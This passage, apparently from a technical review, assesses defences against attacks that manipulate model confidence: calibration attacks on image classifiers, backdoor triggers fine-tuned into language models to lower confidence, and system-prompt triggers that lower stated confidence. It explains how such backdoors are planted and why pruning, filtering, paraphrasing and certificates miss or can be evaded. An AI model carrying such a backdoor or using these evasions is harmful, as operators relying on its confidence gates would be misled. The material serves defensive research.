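| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.129 |
| Penalty on confidence gap in training | 86.6% | 0.049 | 0.604 | 0.389 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 88.2% | 0.033 | 0.609 | 0.384 |
| Misleading feedback to the attacker | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.071 |
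| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses the number that best fits a set of clean images. A larger number lowers every confidence and a smaller one raises them all, so no single number can undo an attack that lowers some confidences and raises others.

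The multi-domain version tries to solve this by fitting one temperature for clean images and one for each direction of attack. It then predicts a temperature for each new image from the network's internal features. Obadinma and colleagues attribute its failure partly to the difficulty of recognising which attack an image has undergone.

The spline method fits a smooth curve that converts raw confidences into calibrated ones. It gave the best ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images and the worst under attack, yet it worked fairly well on traffic signs. Any such curve gives the same corrected score to a right answer whose confidence an attacker has lowered to 0.6 and a wrong answer that was at 0.6 all along.

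Two methods that change training made almost no difference under attack. One adds a penalty for the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each training batch. The other, sharpness-aware training, looks for parameter values where small changes do not increase the loss much.

The defence that misleads the attacker did much better. It slightly adjusts the network's raw scores to misdirect searches based on the output probabilities. This is effective against Square Attack, which depends on those probabilities, but an attacker can avoid relying on them. In a separate test without this defence, Obadinma and colleagues used the transformer's gradients to prepare images that raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.196, although the attack never queried the ResNet. They did not report how the defence performs against gradient-based or transferred attacks. The defence also raised the transformer's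 ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 0.064 to 0.106.

### Adversarial training

Obadinma and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 on ordinary adversarial images, which are designed to change the predicted label. The ECE after the attack fell from 0.606 to 0.431, but accuracy also fell by nine points. For the transformer, the ECE fell only from 0.616 to 0.519, and accuracy dropped from 93.5% to 88.6%.

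They then adapted adversarial training to their own attacks. For each training batch, the method creates an underconfident and an overconfident copy of every image, keeping the predicted label unchanged, and trains the network on both sets. This protected ResNet-50 less than ordinary adversarial training did on CIFAR-100 and on traffic signs, although it reduced accuracy less. A likely reason is that the training images were too weak. The method generates them in ten gradient steps, and the requirement to keep the label rules out the most effective steps. The gradient version of the maximum miscalibration attack raised the undefended ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 only to 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the Square Attack version.

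Light adversarial training left the network well calibrated on clean images but vulnerable to the attack. Three heavily trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers that resist label attacks, were less affected by the attack but poorly calibrated even on clean images, where their ECE was 0.137 to 0.190 and their accuracy was between 62% and 69%. The attack raised their ECE to between 0.209 and 0.248, and one network's ECE rose only from 0.190 to 0.209.

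### Compression scaling

Compression scaling was the best defence on ECE in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. Obadinma and colleagues reasoned that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, so an attack does most of its damage by lowering confidences. Compression scaling divides the confidence scale into 15 bins and moves every confidence into the highest three or four. With three bins, every answer has a confidence of at least 0.8.

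The narrow range alone explains much of the result. If the accuracy is $q$, an attack that keeps the labels can at worst put all right answers at 0.8 and all wrong ones at 1. The ECE is then at most

$$0.2\,q+(1-q)=1-0.8\,q$$

At 88% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.296 with compression and 0.991 without it. The ceiling holds no matter how vulnerable the network is. Setting every confidence to the average accuracy would give an even lower ECE.

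After compression, a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would release every answer, including the wrong ones. Obadinma and colleagues suggest rejecting a fixed share of the lowest-scoring images instead. But if compression keeps the answers in the same order, this rejects the same images as before compression. Under a successful maximum miscalibration attack, many of the rejected answers would be right. They measured only calibration, using the ECE and a similar bin-free measure, and neither shows whether right answers still rank above wrong ones.

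### Certified confidence bounds on attacked images

Obadinma and colleagues ran a small test of Kumar and colleagues' certified lower bound on CIFAR-100 images. They smoothed their ordinary ResNet-50 models with noise of $\sigma$ = 0.25 and used 100,000 noisy copies per image. The average bound was somewhat lower after the underconfidence attack than on the original images or after the overconfidence attack, but the error ranges were so wide that they did not consider the difference dramatic.

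The smoothed classifier's accuracy changed more. It was 74% on the original images, 59% after the underconfidence attack and 76% after the overconfidence attack. The underconfidence attack did not change the ordinary classifier's labels, but it probably moved many images so close to the boundary between two labels that noise could push them across it.

The certificates do not cover these attacks, because the largest possible certified radius here is 0.95 and the attack's changes can have an $\ell_2$ norm of about 19. The lower bounds are similar in practice, but the certificates do not guarantee this.

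### The argument that adversarial training already protects confidence

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2025) that a network that resists label attacks also gives more trustworthy uncertainty estimates under common attacks on confidence. They conclude that developers do not need a special defence.

Their theory covers a choice between two labels, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability that an input belongs to A. With unlimited data, ordinary training ends when the model's probability for A, written $\alpha$, equals $z$. In adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is right by up to $\beta$, so the average loss for that input becomes

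$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the probability at which training settles:

$$\alpha=z-\beta\,(2z-1)$$

If $z$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.2, the model gives label A a probability of 0.74. Adversarial training therefore makes the model underconfident, and a stronger attacker makes it more so. Ledda and colleagues infer that overconfidence attacks become harder because the model's confidence starts lower. They also argue that underconfidence attacks become harder because, with two labels, uncertainty is greatest where the predicted label changes, and a robust model keeps its inputs away from that point.

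The second inference still allows large changes in confidence. In the example, an attacker who can move the probability by 0.2 can lower it from 0.74 to 0.54 without changing the label. The attack is also easier from 0.74 than from 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate would send an answer at 0.74 to a reviewer even without an attack. More basically, the theorem assumes $\beta$, so a proof that adversarial training protects confidence would have to show that it makes $\beta$ smaller than ordinary training does.

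Recalibrating the model does not remove the problem. Using a temperature to raise confidence from 0.74 back to 0.9 multiplies the log-odds by 2.1, which also widens the range of confidence an attacker can reach. An attack that could reach 0.94 before recalibration could reach 0.997 afterwards.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 RobustBench networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, on 8,000 images from each dataset. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the label probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and greatest when all labels are equally likely. For each image, they ran one attack to raise the entropy and another to lower it, and called the difference between the two resulting entropies the uncertainty span.

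The average span for the CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. This excludes one network with a span of 0.15, which Ledda and colleagues marked as unreliable because its design hides the gradients the attack needs. On ImageNet the spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. An attacker can therefore move the entropy of even these robust networks by 15% to 40% of the scale.

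Resistance to label attacks only roughly predicted the size of the span. The CIFAR-10 network with the widest span still labelled 63.9% of images correctly under label attacks, while a network with a span of 0.34 labelled only 52.5% correctly and had low confidence even on clean images. The widest-span network also failed to detect unfamiliar images that an attacker had disguised as familiar ones. Its AUROC for separating the two by entropy fell from 0.840 to 0.348, while the AUROCs of five other robust networks fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68.

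None of these classifier tests included an ordinarily trained network, so they do not show how much adversarial training helped. Ledda and colleagues made that comparison only for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a photograph. The average span was 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for a robust one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

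### The comparison by Emde and colleagues

Emde and colleagues attacked both standard and adversarially trained networks, with the label held fixed. The table gives the networks' calibration errors in percent, measured with a variant of the ECE whose bins all contain the same number of answers. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 2/255 on ImageNet or 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
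|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 | 3.06 | 20.69 |
| Lower the true label's probability | 47.23 | 11.62 | 18.79 | 23.51 |
| Lower every confidence | 25.17 | 13.54 | 11.87 | 25.59 |
| Raise every confidence | 23.72 | 0.91 | 5.19 | 11.92 |

Emde and colleagues stress two results on ImageNet that come from different attacks. The standard network's rise to 47.23% comes from an attack that lowers the probability of the true label, which reduces confidence in right answers and tends to increase it in wrong ones. The adversarially trained network's rise from 9.03% to 13.54% comes from an attack that lowers every confidence. The first attack leaves the standard network at 47.23% and the adversarially trained one at 11.62%, and the second leaves them at 25.17% and 13.54%. Adversarial training gives a large advantage in both cases.

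On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappears. The adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 20.69% before any attack, higher than the standard network's error under the worst attack in the table. Adversarial training limited the increase in error from attacks to at most 4.9 points, but it also made the network's confidence a poor guide to its accuracy.

### How far the two findings conflict

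The studies differ in what the attacker may do and in how they measure the damage.

| | Obadinma and colleagues | Ledda and colleagues | Emde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Output probabilities | Gradients | Gradients |
| Largest change per pixel value | About 13/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 2/255 or 3/255 on ImageNet |
| Label must stay the same | Yes | No | Yes |
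| Attacker uses the right answers | Yes | No | In some attacks |
| Main measure | ECE | Entropy span and signed calibration gap | ECE with equal-sized bins |
| Standard classifier for comparison | Yes | No | Yes |

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Besides the span, Ledda and colleagues report a signed version of the ECE, which is positive for underconfident networks and negative for overconfident ones. Gaps of opposite sign in different bins cancel, so the result is close to the overall accuracy minus the mean confidence. In the earlier set of ten answers, the attack that raised the ECE to about 0.64 leaves a signed gap of only −0.10, because the accuracy is 0.60 and the mean confidence is 0.70. The most harmful kind of attack can therefore leave the signed gap near zero.

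Holding the label fixed also matters because an attack that pushes all the probabilities toward equality may change some labels, which lowers accuracy along with confidence and makes the signed gap look smaller. In tests by Ledda and colleagues, underconfidence attacks moved the ImageNet networks' signed gaps by 0.08 to 0.14, and overconfidence attacks by 0.09 to 0.27.

Emde and colleagues found that their networks' confidence changed much less under attack after adversarial training, as Ledda and colleagues would expect. Raising every confidence cut the calibration error of both adversarially trained networks, which confirms that they were underconfident. The two groups disagree about whether this stability counts as protection. A network whose confidence hardly changes but is 20 points off on average resists manipulation, but its scores are still too inaccurate for a gate to use without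 correction.

How much adversarial training helps also depends on its strength relative to the attack. Obadinma and colleagues used only light adversarial training on their ResNet-50 to preserve accuracy, and its ECE on CIFAR-100 still reached 0.431 under an attack with access to the correct labels. That result makes it hard to claim that adversarial training is enough by itself. Even Emde and colleagues' adversarial calibration training left large certified errors at the larger radii.

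### Whether the defences reach language models

All three studies tested only image models, and Ledda and colleagues leave generative models and foundation models to future work. It is unclear from these studies whether anyone has tried these defences on a language model under a confidence attack. In the closest experiment, Khanmohammadi and colleagues adversarially trained probes, but they attacked the images rather than the text and kept the vision-language models frozen.

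Recalibration would be easy to try, since temperature scaling needs only the raw token scores and compression needs only a confidence score. The image results give little reason to expect temperature scaling to withstand an attack. Compression depends on high accuracy. If a language model gets 40% of its answers right and compression gives every answer a confidence of at least 0.8, the ECE is at least 0.4 even without an attack.

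## Defences against a hidden trigger that shifts token probabilities

The defences described so far assume that the attacker changes the input but not the model. An attacker who can fine-tune the model before the operator installs it can instead plant a backdoor, by training the model to behave normally unless the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly, but agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess the phrase to find this fault.

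Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed RanMASK), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor that changes a model's confidence and is designed to leave its answer unchanged. In their illustration, a model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 0.93, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 without the trigger, and 0.27, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.25 with it. The first option has the highest probability both times, but the medical gate would release the answer given without the trigger and send the other to a reviewer.

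The trigger in these experiments only lowers confidence. An attacker could presumably use the same training to raise it by choosing a target distribution with nearly all the probability on one option.

### How the backdoor gets into the weights

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 34B) on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with the trigger. On triggered questions, the training reduced the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from a target distribution $u$ to the model's probabilities $p$:

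$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)=\sum_i u_i\ln\frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

The target distribution was almost uniform, with the answer's probability slightly above the rest. On the clean half of the data, training rewarded the model for repeating its original answer.

They tried three kinds of trigger:

- a short string inserted just before the final "Answer:"
- a change of that final "Answer:" to "The answer is"
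- a rewrite of the instructions in Shakespearean style by GPT-4

An attack on a question succeeds if the trigger raises the entropy of the option probabilities by any amount. Zeng and colleagues also calculated a success rate from conformal prediction, which counts an attack as successful if the set of plausible options grows, and reported the lower of the two rates. The abstract gives a success rate of 100% for all four models and all three triggers, but the detailed results show 100% for the three smaller models and between 93.6% and 97.2% for Yi 34B.

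Inserting the trigger string reduced Mistral's accuracy from 74.6% to 63.4%, so the trigger changed the model's answer on at least 11% of the questions. This is unsurprising when the top option's probability leads by only a few hundredths. The questions had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". If the attack had made the distribution exactly uniform, every confidence would be about 0.17, and at 63.4% accuracy the ECE would be about 0.47.

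### Three defences on one model

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences, all on Mistral 7B with the inserted string. The table lists their results alongside two for the same model and trigger without a defence.

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on clean questions | 100% |
| Filtering odd words from the prompt (ONION) | 98% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights | 76.8% |
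| No defence, prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | 76.8% |
| No defence, biomedical questions | 57.2% |

The last two rows make the pruning result look less impressive, since changing the prompt or the subject, neither of which is a defence, weakened the attack on Mistral at least as much as pruning did. On the other three models, the success rate stayed at or above 95.6% with the step-by-step prompt and 93.5% on biomedical questions, although the attackers had used no biomedical questions in training.

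The success rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of harm. Adding a harmless phrase to a prompt would slightly raise or lower the entropy, so a trigger with no real effect might still "succeed" on about half of the questions by the entropy measure. A rate of 100% can mean that confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.27, or that it fell by only 0.01 on every question. To judge a defence, an operator would need the mean confidence and the ECE on clean and triggered questions, before and after the defence. *Uncertainty is Fragile* reports only the success rates. It also doesn't explain why the defences failed, but the way the attack works suggests some reasons.

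**Fine-tuning on clean questions** trains the attacked model to match the original model's answer distributions. The training signal for each option's raw score is the difference between the model's probability and the target probability, $p_i-u_i$. Suppose the attacked model gives the four options of a clean question probabilities of 0.92, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, and the original gave them 0.93, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The largest difference is 0.01, so the weights hardly move. If the same question contained the trigger, the first option's probability would be 0.27, and the difference would be 0.66. That signal could remove the backdoor, but the defender would have to include the trigger in the training questions and does not know what it is.

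Further training on clean questions has little left to correct, because half of the poisoned training set already consisted of such questions with their original answers. Fine-tuning is also weak against some ordinary backdoors. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) describes recent ones that survive normal fine-tuning.

**Filtering odd words.** ONION, a defence published in 2021, looks for words that do not fit their surroundings. It relies on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text natural. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the perplexity is

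$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p_j\Bigr)$$

One defence is to delete the tokens that raise a prompt's perplexity, since they may be the trigger. For example, five tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10, and inserting a nonsense token with a probability of 0.0001 raises it to about 32. Zeng and colleagues tested this defence with a small model, Qwen2 1.5B, calculating perplexity. When they gave the shortened prompts to the attacked model, its uncertainty still rose on 98% of the questions.

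This is probably because a person wrote their trigger string. If its words are about as predictable as the rest of the prompt, deleting them does not lower the prompt's perplexity, so the filter leaves them in. Even if a filter removed one or two of them, the rest might still set off the backdoor.

An inserted string is also the easiest of the three triggers for ONION to remove. The phrase "The answer is" contains no odd word to delete. In a Shakespearean prompt, many words are slightly unusual, and deleting them all would remove much of the instructions. Chapagain and colleagues also warn that subtle changes of syntax or style can evade detection.

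**Pruning.** The third defence sets the 20% of weights closest to zero to exactly zero when the model runs. Weights this small should contribute little to normal answers, so pruning them would remove a backdoor hidden there with little effect on those answers. But Zeng and colleagues had planted the backdoor with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and typically changes almost every weight a little. If training moved one weight from 0.500 to 0.504, pruning keeps it together with the attacker's change. If another weight is 0.001, pruning removes it whether or not the attacker touched it. The remaining 80% of weights, including all the large ones, keep any changes the attacker made.

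Some of the drop in success rate to 76.8% may occur because pruning also makes the model less certain about clean questions, which leaves the trigger less room to raise the entropy. That part of the drop would not be protection, and the gate would become less useful. Checking this requires accuracy and confidence on clean questions after pruning, which the paper does not report.

### Why a certificate on the input does not help

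A certificate compares two inputs to the same model. Here the attacker has changed the model. Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the smoothed confidence of the original model, with weights $\theta$, on a clean question $x$. Let $\theta^*$ be the altered weights and $x'$ the question with the trigger. The operator wants to know how far the confidence on the screen is from the one the original model would have given, and that distance has two parts:

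$$|g_{\theta^*}(x')-g_\theta(x)|\;\le\;|g_{\theta^*}(x')-g_{\theta^*}(x)|+|g_{\theta^*}(x)-g_\theta(x)|$$

A perturbation radius limits only the first part. The second part, the difference between two models that read the same text, can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose an attacker trains a model to be unsure about one drug, so that its confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.30. A masking certificate might guarantee that changing one word moves the confidence by at most 0.10. The certificate is valid for the altered model, but it only guarantees that the confidence stays between 0.20 and 0.40, which is still far too low. Bounds on the calibration error of a whole test set can also hold despite the manipulation when the test questions do not contain the trigger.

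Zeng and colleagues wanted the second part to be small, because a change on clean questions might reveal the backdoor. Their training may still have altered that part, since it rewarded the model for putting as much probability as possible on its original answers to clean questions, which can raise confidence. The check they describe on clean questions measures accuracy, not confidence.

The masking theorem holds for any weights, including altered ones, so a short trigger has a limited effect on a smoothed model. If a five-word trigger is inserted into a 50-word question, and each masked copy shows only five words with no placeholders for the rest, the trigger can move the average confidence by at most 0.39. If each copy shows ten words, the limit is 0.65. Even the stricter limit would let a confidence of 0.93 fall to 0.54, well below the gate's threshold. The bound is useless against the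 Shakespearean rewrite, as it is against any paraphrase.

An attacker who expects masking can also get around the first part by training the model to lower its confidence whenever the mask placeholder appears. Every copy of every question contains the placeholder, so the clean and attacked questions score equally badly and the certificate shows no problem. A trigger that replaces "Answer:" with "The answer is" can have the same effect if the operator's template already ends with "The answer is", because every question then contains the trigger.

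A guarantee against this attack must hold for a given number of changes to the training data, rather than to the input. Conformal prediction has a few such guarantees. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider an attacker who alters up to $k$ of the examples that set the threshold, and enlarge the prediction sets to allow for the worst such change. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, divide these examples into separate groups, build one prediction set from each group, and keep an option only if most of the sets contain it. With 11 groups, an attacker who alters three examples can change at most three sets. An option that appeared in nine sets therefore still appears in at least six, which is a majority, and stays in the final set.

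These guarantees help an operator who holds the training data, but not one who downloads finished weights from a stranger or whose provider is the attacker. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned examples. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes attacks that write the link between trigger and behaviour directly into the weights.

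### Defences from 2025 and 2026

About fifteen searches of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no later defence tested on a trigger that changes only confidence. The searches did not cover every possible wording, so one may exist.

Part of the reason may be how the field defines a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the attacker picks a target label, and the attack succeeds when the trigger makes the model predict it. A detector that searches for words that force a particular label would miss a trigger that shifts probabilities without changing the label.

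The closest candidate defence, *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does use token probabilities. It found that a backdoored model writes the attacker's chosen sentence with unusually high and steady confidence. The detector slides a window along the output and raises an alarm when the token probabilities stay high. It caught nearly all triggered outputs in most of the paper's tests, with very few false alarms. But the targets in those tests were fixed text, such as a web address or a script. The trigger of Zeng and colleagues lowers confidence, and a multiple-choice answer can be a single token, so the output would have neither the high probabilities nor the length the detector requires.

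*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It uses twelve published backdoors, covering four models and three triggers (a female first name, an informal greeting and a morning timestamp). It asks each backdoored model for its confidence on 200 triggered questions and 200 matching clean ones. The same design could test a defence against confidence triggers by repeating the questions after applying the defence. However, these backdoors make the model answer true-or-false questions falsely, so they do not separate a change in confidence from a change in the answer.

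## Paraphrasing, filtering and smoothing to protect stated confidence

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights may still be able to put a trigger in the text it reads. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu searched for triggers that lower a language model's verbal confidence, then tested five defences. In the NeurIPS 2025 abstract, they call common defences "largely ineffective or counterproductive". Their results support this for paraphrasing and filtering, but less clearly for a defence that averages over altered copies of the prompt.

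### Attacks guided by the stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and GPT-3.5-turbo, with smaller runs on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They used three question sets: MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning). They tested 200 questions from each and asked for a confidence in four ways:

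- The direct prompt asks for the letter of the answer and a confidence, such as "A, 80%".
- The step-by-step prompt asks the model to reason first.
- The multi-step prompt asks for a confidence at every step and at the end, and the score is the geometric mean of them all. Four steps at 90%, 80%, 70% and 80% and a final 90% give a score of 82%.
- Repeated sampling takes three step-by-step replies, keeps the most common answer and averages the stated confidences.

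Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers hardly changed stated confidence. On film reviews that other researchers had altered to mislead models, mean confidence fell by at most 5 points out of 100, while GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%. This is a weakness for a confidence gate, because the model made more mistakes with almost the same confidence, although Obadinma and Zhu count it as robustness.

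The attack was then given access to the stated confidence and kept only changes that lowered it. Two versions deleted each word of the question in turn to find the words that mattered most, then replaced those with synonyms or misspellings. Two others changed words or letters at random. Every altered question had to score at least 0.8 on a measure of similarity to the original.

The version that randomly replaced, swapped or deleted words lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions. Obadinma and Zhu put the typical drop on affected inputs at about 20 points, enough to take an answer from 90% to 70%, below the medical gate's 80% threshold. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o had smaller drops of 11 to 14 points on affected inputs.

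### Keeping the answer fixed

This attack also changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, so it is not strictly confidence manipulation. Obadinma and Zhu therefore repeated it, rejecting any edit that changed the answer. The table compares mean drops over the three question sets and four ways of asking.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer free to change | 10.2 points | 5.1 points |
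| Answer must stay the same | 9.2 points | 5.0 points |

Requiring the attack to keep the answer the same made almost no difference. An attacker can therefore lower verbal confidence without changing the answer, but the attack has to aim for this. When the synonym attack was free to change answers, Llama's direct confidence on TruthfulQA fell by 19.3 points on affected questions, but by only 0.2 points where the answer stayed the same.

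### The trigger in the defence tests

The defence tests used a different attack, which adds a fixed trigger to the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every question. Obadinma and Zhu found the trigger with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection and recombination.

One version of the search, which needs only the model's replies, starts with 20 candidates of 20 random words each, taken from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. It measures how far each candidate lowers the mean confidence on a sample of questions and keeps the best four. It makes new candidates by joining the beginning of one to the end of another and by replacing a fifth of the words at random. After 20 to 50 rounds, the best candidate becomes the trigger.

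A second version produces triggers in fluent English. GPT-4 is instructed to write starting sentences that encourage low confidence indirectly, and it later merges and rewords the best ones. The published example is about 100 words of instructions to convey doubt, respond cautiously and put off decisions when unsure. By Obadinma and Zhu's formula, a search of 100 rounds takes about 113,000 model calls. The attacker can then reuse the trigger indefinitely.

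The fluent trigger lowered mean confidence by 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.7 points on GPT-3.5, and by 16.7 points in the worst case. It changed only about 7% of correct answers on each model, so it comes close to pure confidence manipulation. A trigger found on TruthfulQA also worked on the other two question sets, with mean drops of 9.3 and 5.6 points. By contrast, Khanmohammadi and colleagues had to compute their image attack separately for each image and found no single perturbation that worked on all of them.

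The random-word trigger was stronger on Llama (10.3 points) and weaker on GPT-3.5 (1.6 points). Obadinma and Zhu used the fluent trigger for most defence tests because it is harder to filter out.

### Paraphrasing the system prompt

In the paraphrase defence, GPT-3.5 is told to rewrite the system prompt, including any trigger in it, in under 200 words. The model under test then receives the rewritten prompt with the user's question. The idea comes from work on jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Many jailbreak triggers are strings of odd tokens that work only in their exact form, so a rewrite destroys them.

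The fluent trigger works through its meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. For example, a request for the model to be cautious is still a request for caution after GPT-3.5 rewords it. The rewording may even strengthen the trigger by merging it into the instructions on how to report confidence.

### Averaging over altered copies

SmoothLLM is another defence against jailbreaks. In Obadinma and Zhu's version, the defender makes five copies of the system prompt and replaces 10% of the characters in each with random ones. The model answers the question once with each copy, and the defender returns the most common answer and the average of the five stated confidences.

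The method resembles randomized smoothing but has no certificate here. The masking certificate works because most copies hide all of the attacker's words, but a copy with one wrong character in ten still shows nearly all of a 100-word trigger. A five-letter word has a 59% chance of staying intact, and a model can often read a misspelled word anyway. Five copies are also too few. The inequality that limits the sampling error of the average to 0.019 for 5,000 copies limits it only to 0.6 for five, on a scale from 0 to 1.

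Another flaw is that the average ignores replies that disagree with the majority answer. If three copies answer B with 90% confidence and two answer C with 90%, the method reports B with 90%. Counting the two dissenting replies as zero support for B would give 54%.

### How much the two defences changed confidence

The table shows the drop in mean confidence for Llama-3-8B, in points, compared with a clean system prompt and no defence. Negative figures are rises. Obadinma and Zhu don't make the baseline for the triggered prompts entirely clear, but this is the most natural reading. The no-defence column comes from their separate test of the attack.

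| Questions and prompt | Trigger, no defence | Paraphrased, clean | Paraphrased, triggered | SmoothLLM, clean | SmoothLLM, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.9 | 0.5 | 34.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| MedMCQA, step by step | 0.4 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| MedMCQA, multi-step | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| TruthfulQA, direct | 0.4 | −1.6 | 7.2 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA, step by step | 1.9 | 5.2 | 24.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
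| TruthfulQA, multi-step | 7.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| StrategyQA, direct | 13.6 | −24.8 | −15.3 | −14.4 | −7.1 |
| StrategyQA, step by step | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step | 3.0 | −1.8 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.7 |

With the direct prompt on MedMCQA, the trigger alone lowered mean confidence from about 88% by less than a percentage point. After paraphrasing, the same trigger lowered it to about 53%. Adding this defence would have turned a harmless attack into one that sends most answers to a reviewer.

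Paraphrasing also changed stated confidence when there was no trigger to remove. On StrategyQA with the direct prompt, it raised the mean from 43% to about 68%. The 43% was odd, because a model can get half of true-or-false questions right by guessing and so should never state less than 50%. The paraphrase may have repaired a bad prompt, but an operator who had set a confidence threshold for the old prompt would still release many more answers than intended.

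An operator who runs a defence on every input can adjust the confidence threshold to account for the defence's usual effect. The important measure is then how much confidence differs between triggered and clean prompts after both have gone through the defence. The next table averages the absolute changes over the nine combinations. The last column for each defence is calculated from Obadinma and Zhu's figures.

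| | Trigger, no defence | Paraphrase: change to clean prompts | Paraphrase: remaining effect of trigger | SmoothLLM: change to clean prompts | SmoothLLM: remaining effect of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.9 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

On GPT-3.5, paraphrasing a clean prompt changed confidence more than the attack did. SmoothLLM roughly halved the trigger's effect on both models, but it also shifted confidence on clean prompts. This shift was larger than the undefended attack's effect on Llama and about half that effect on GPT-3.5. SmoothLLM worked better than "largely ineffective" suggests, but its protection is modest and requires five times as many model calls. The largest remaining effect was 9.9 points, on GPT-3.5's multi-step answers to StrategyQA.

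These figures describe mean confidence, but a gate acts on single answers. Paraphrasing a clean prompt changed the stated confidence on 34% to 95% of questions, depending on the model, question set and prompt. SmoothLLM changed it on 50% to 100%. Some of these changes are artefacts of averaging, since models usually state round numbers such as 80 or 90 and the average of five rarely equals any one of them. Obadinma and Zhu do not report how many answers crossed a threshold, which an operator would need to know.

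### Filters

A filter tries to recognise a triggered prompt and block it before the model answers. Obadinma and Zhu tried three:

- **Perplexity.** This filter blocks a prompt that a language model finds too unnatural. They set the limit separately for each combination at the lowest value that let every clean prompt through. It needs token probabilities, so they tested it only on Llama.
- **LLM-Guard.** This toolkit contains several trained detectors. Its detector for prompt injections, which are instructions smuggled into an input, recognised none of the triggers, so they used the one that looks for gibberish.
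- **GPT-4.** This filter asks GPT-4 for a yes or no on whether the prompt tries to lower confidence scores or contains nonsense.

The table shows the share of prompts that each filter blocked. The attacked prompts include only those where the fluent trigger lowered the confidence.

| Questions and prompt | Perplexity, attacked | LLM-Guard, attacked | LLM-Guard, clean | GPT-4, attacked | GPT-4, clean |
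|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, direct | 7.7% | 20.5% | 12.4% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| MedMCQA, step by step | 21.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA, multi-step | 74.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA, direct | 0.0% | 37.5% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| TruthfulQA, step by step | 21.4% | 100.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA, multi-step | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% |
| StrategyQA, direct | 29.6% | 37.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
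| StrategyQA, step by step | 21.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| StrategyQA, multi-step | 49.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.2% | 11.1% |

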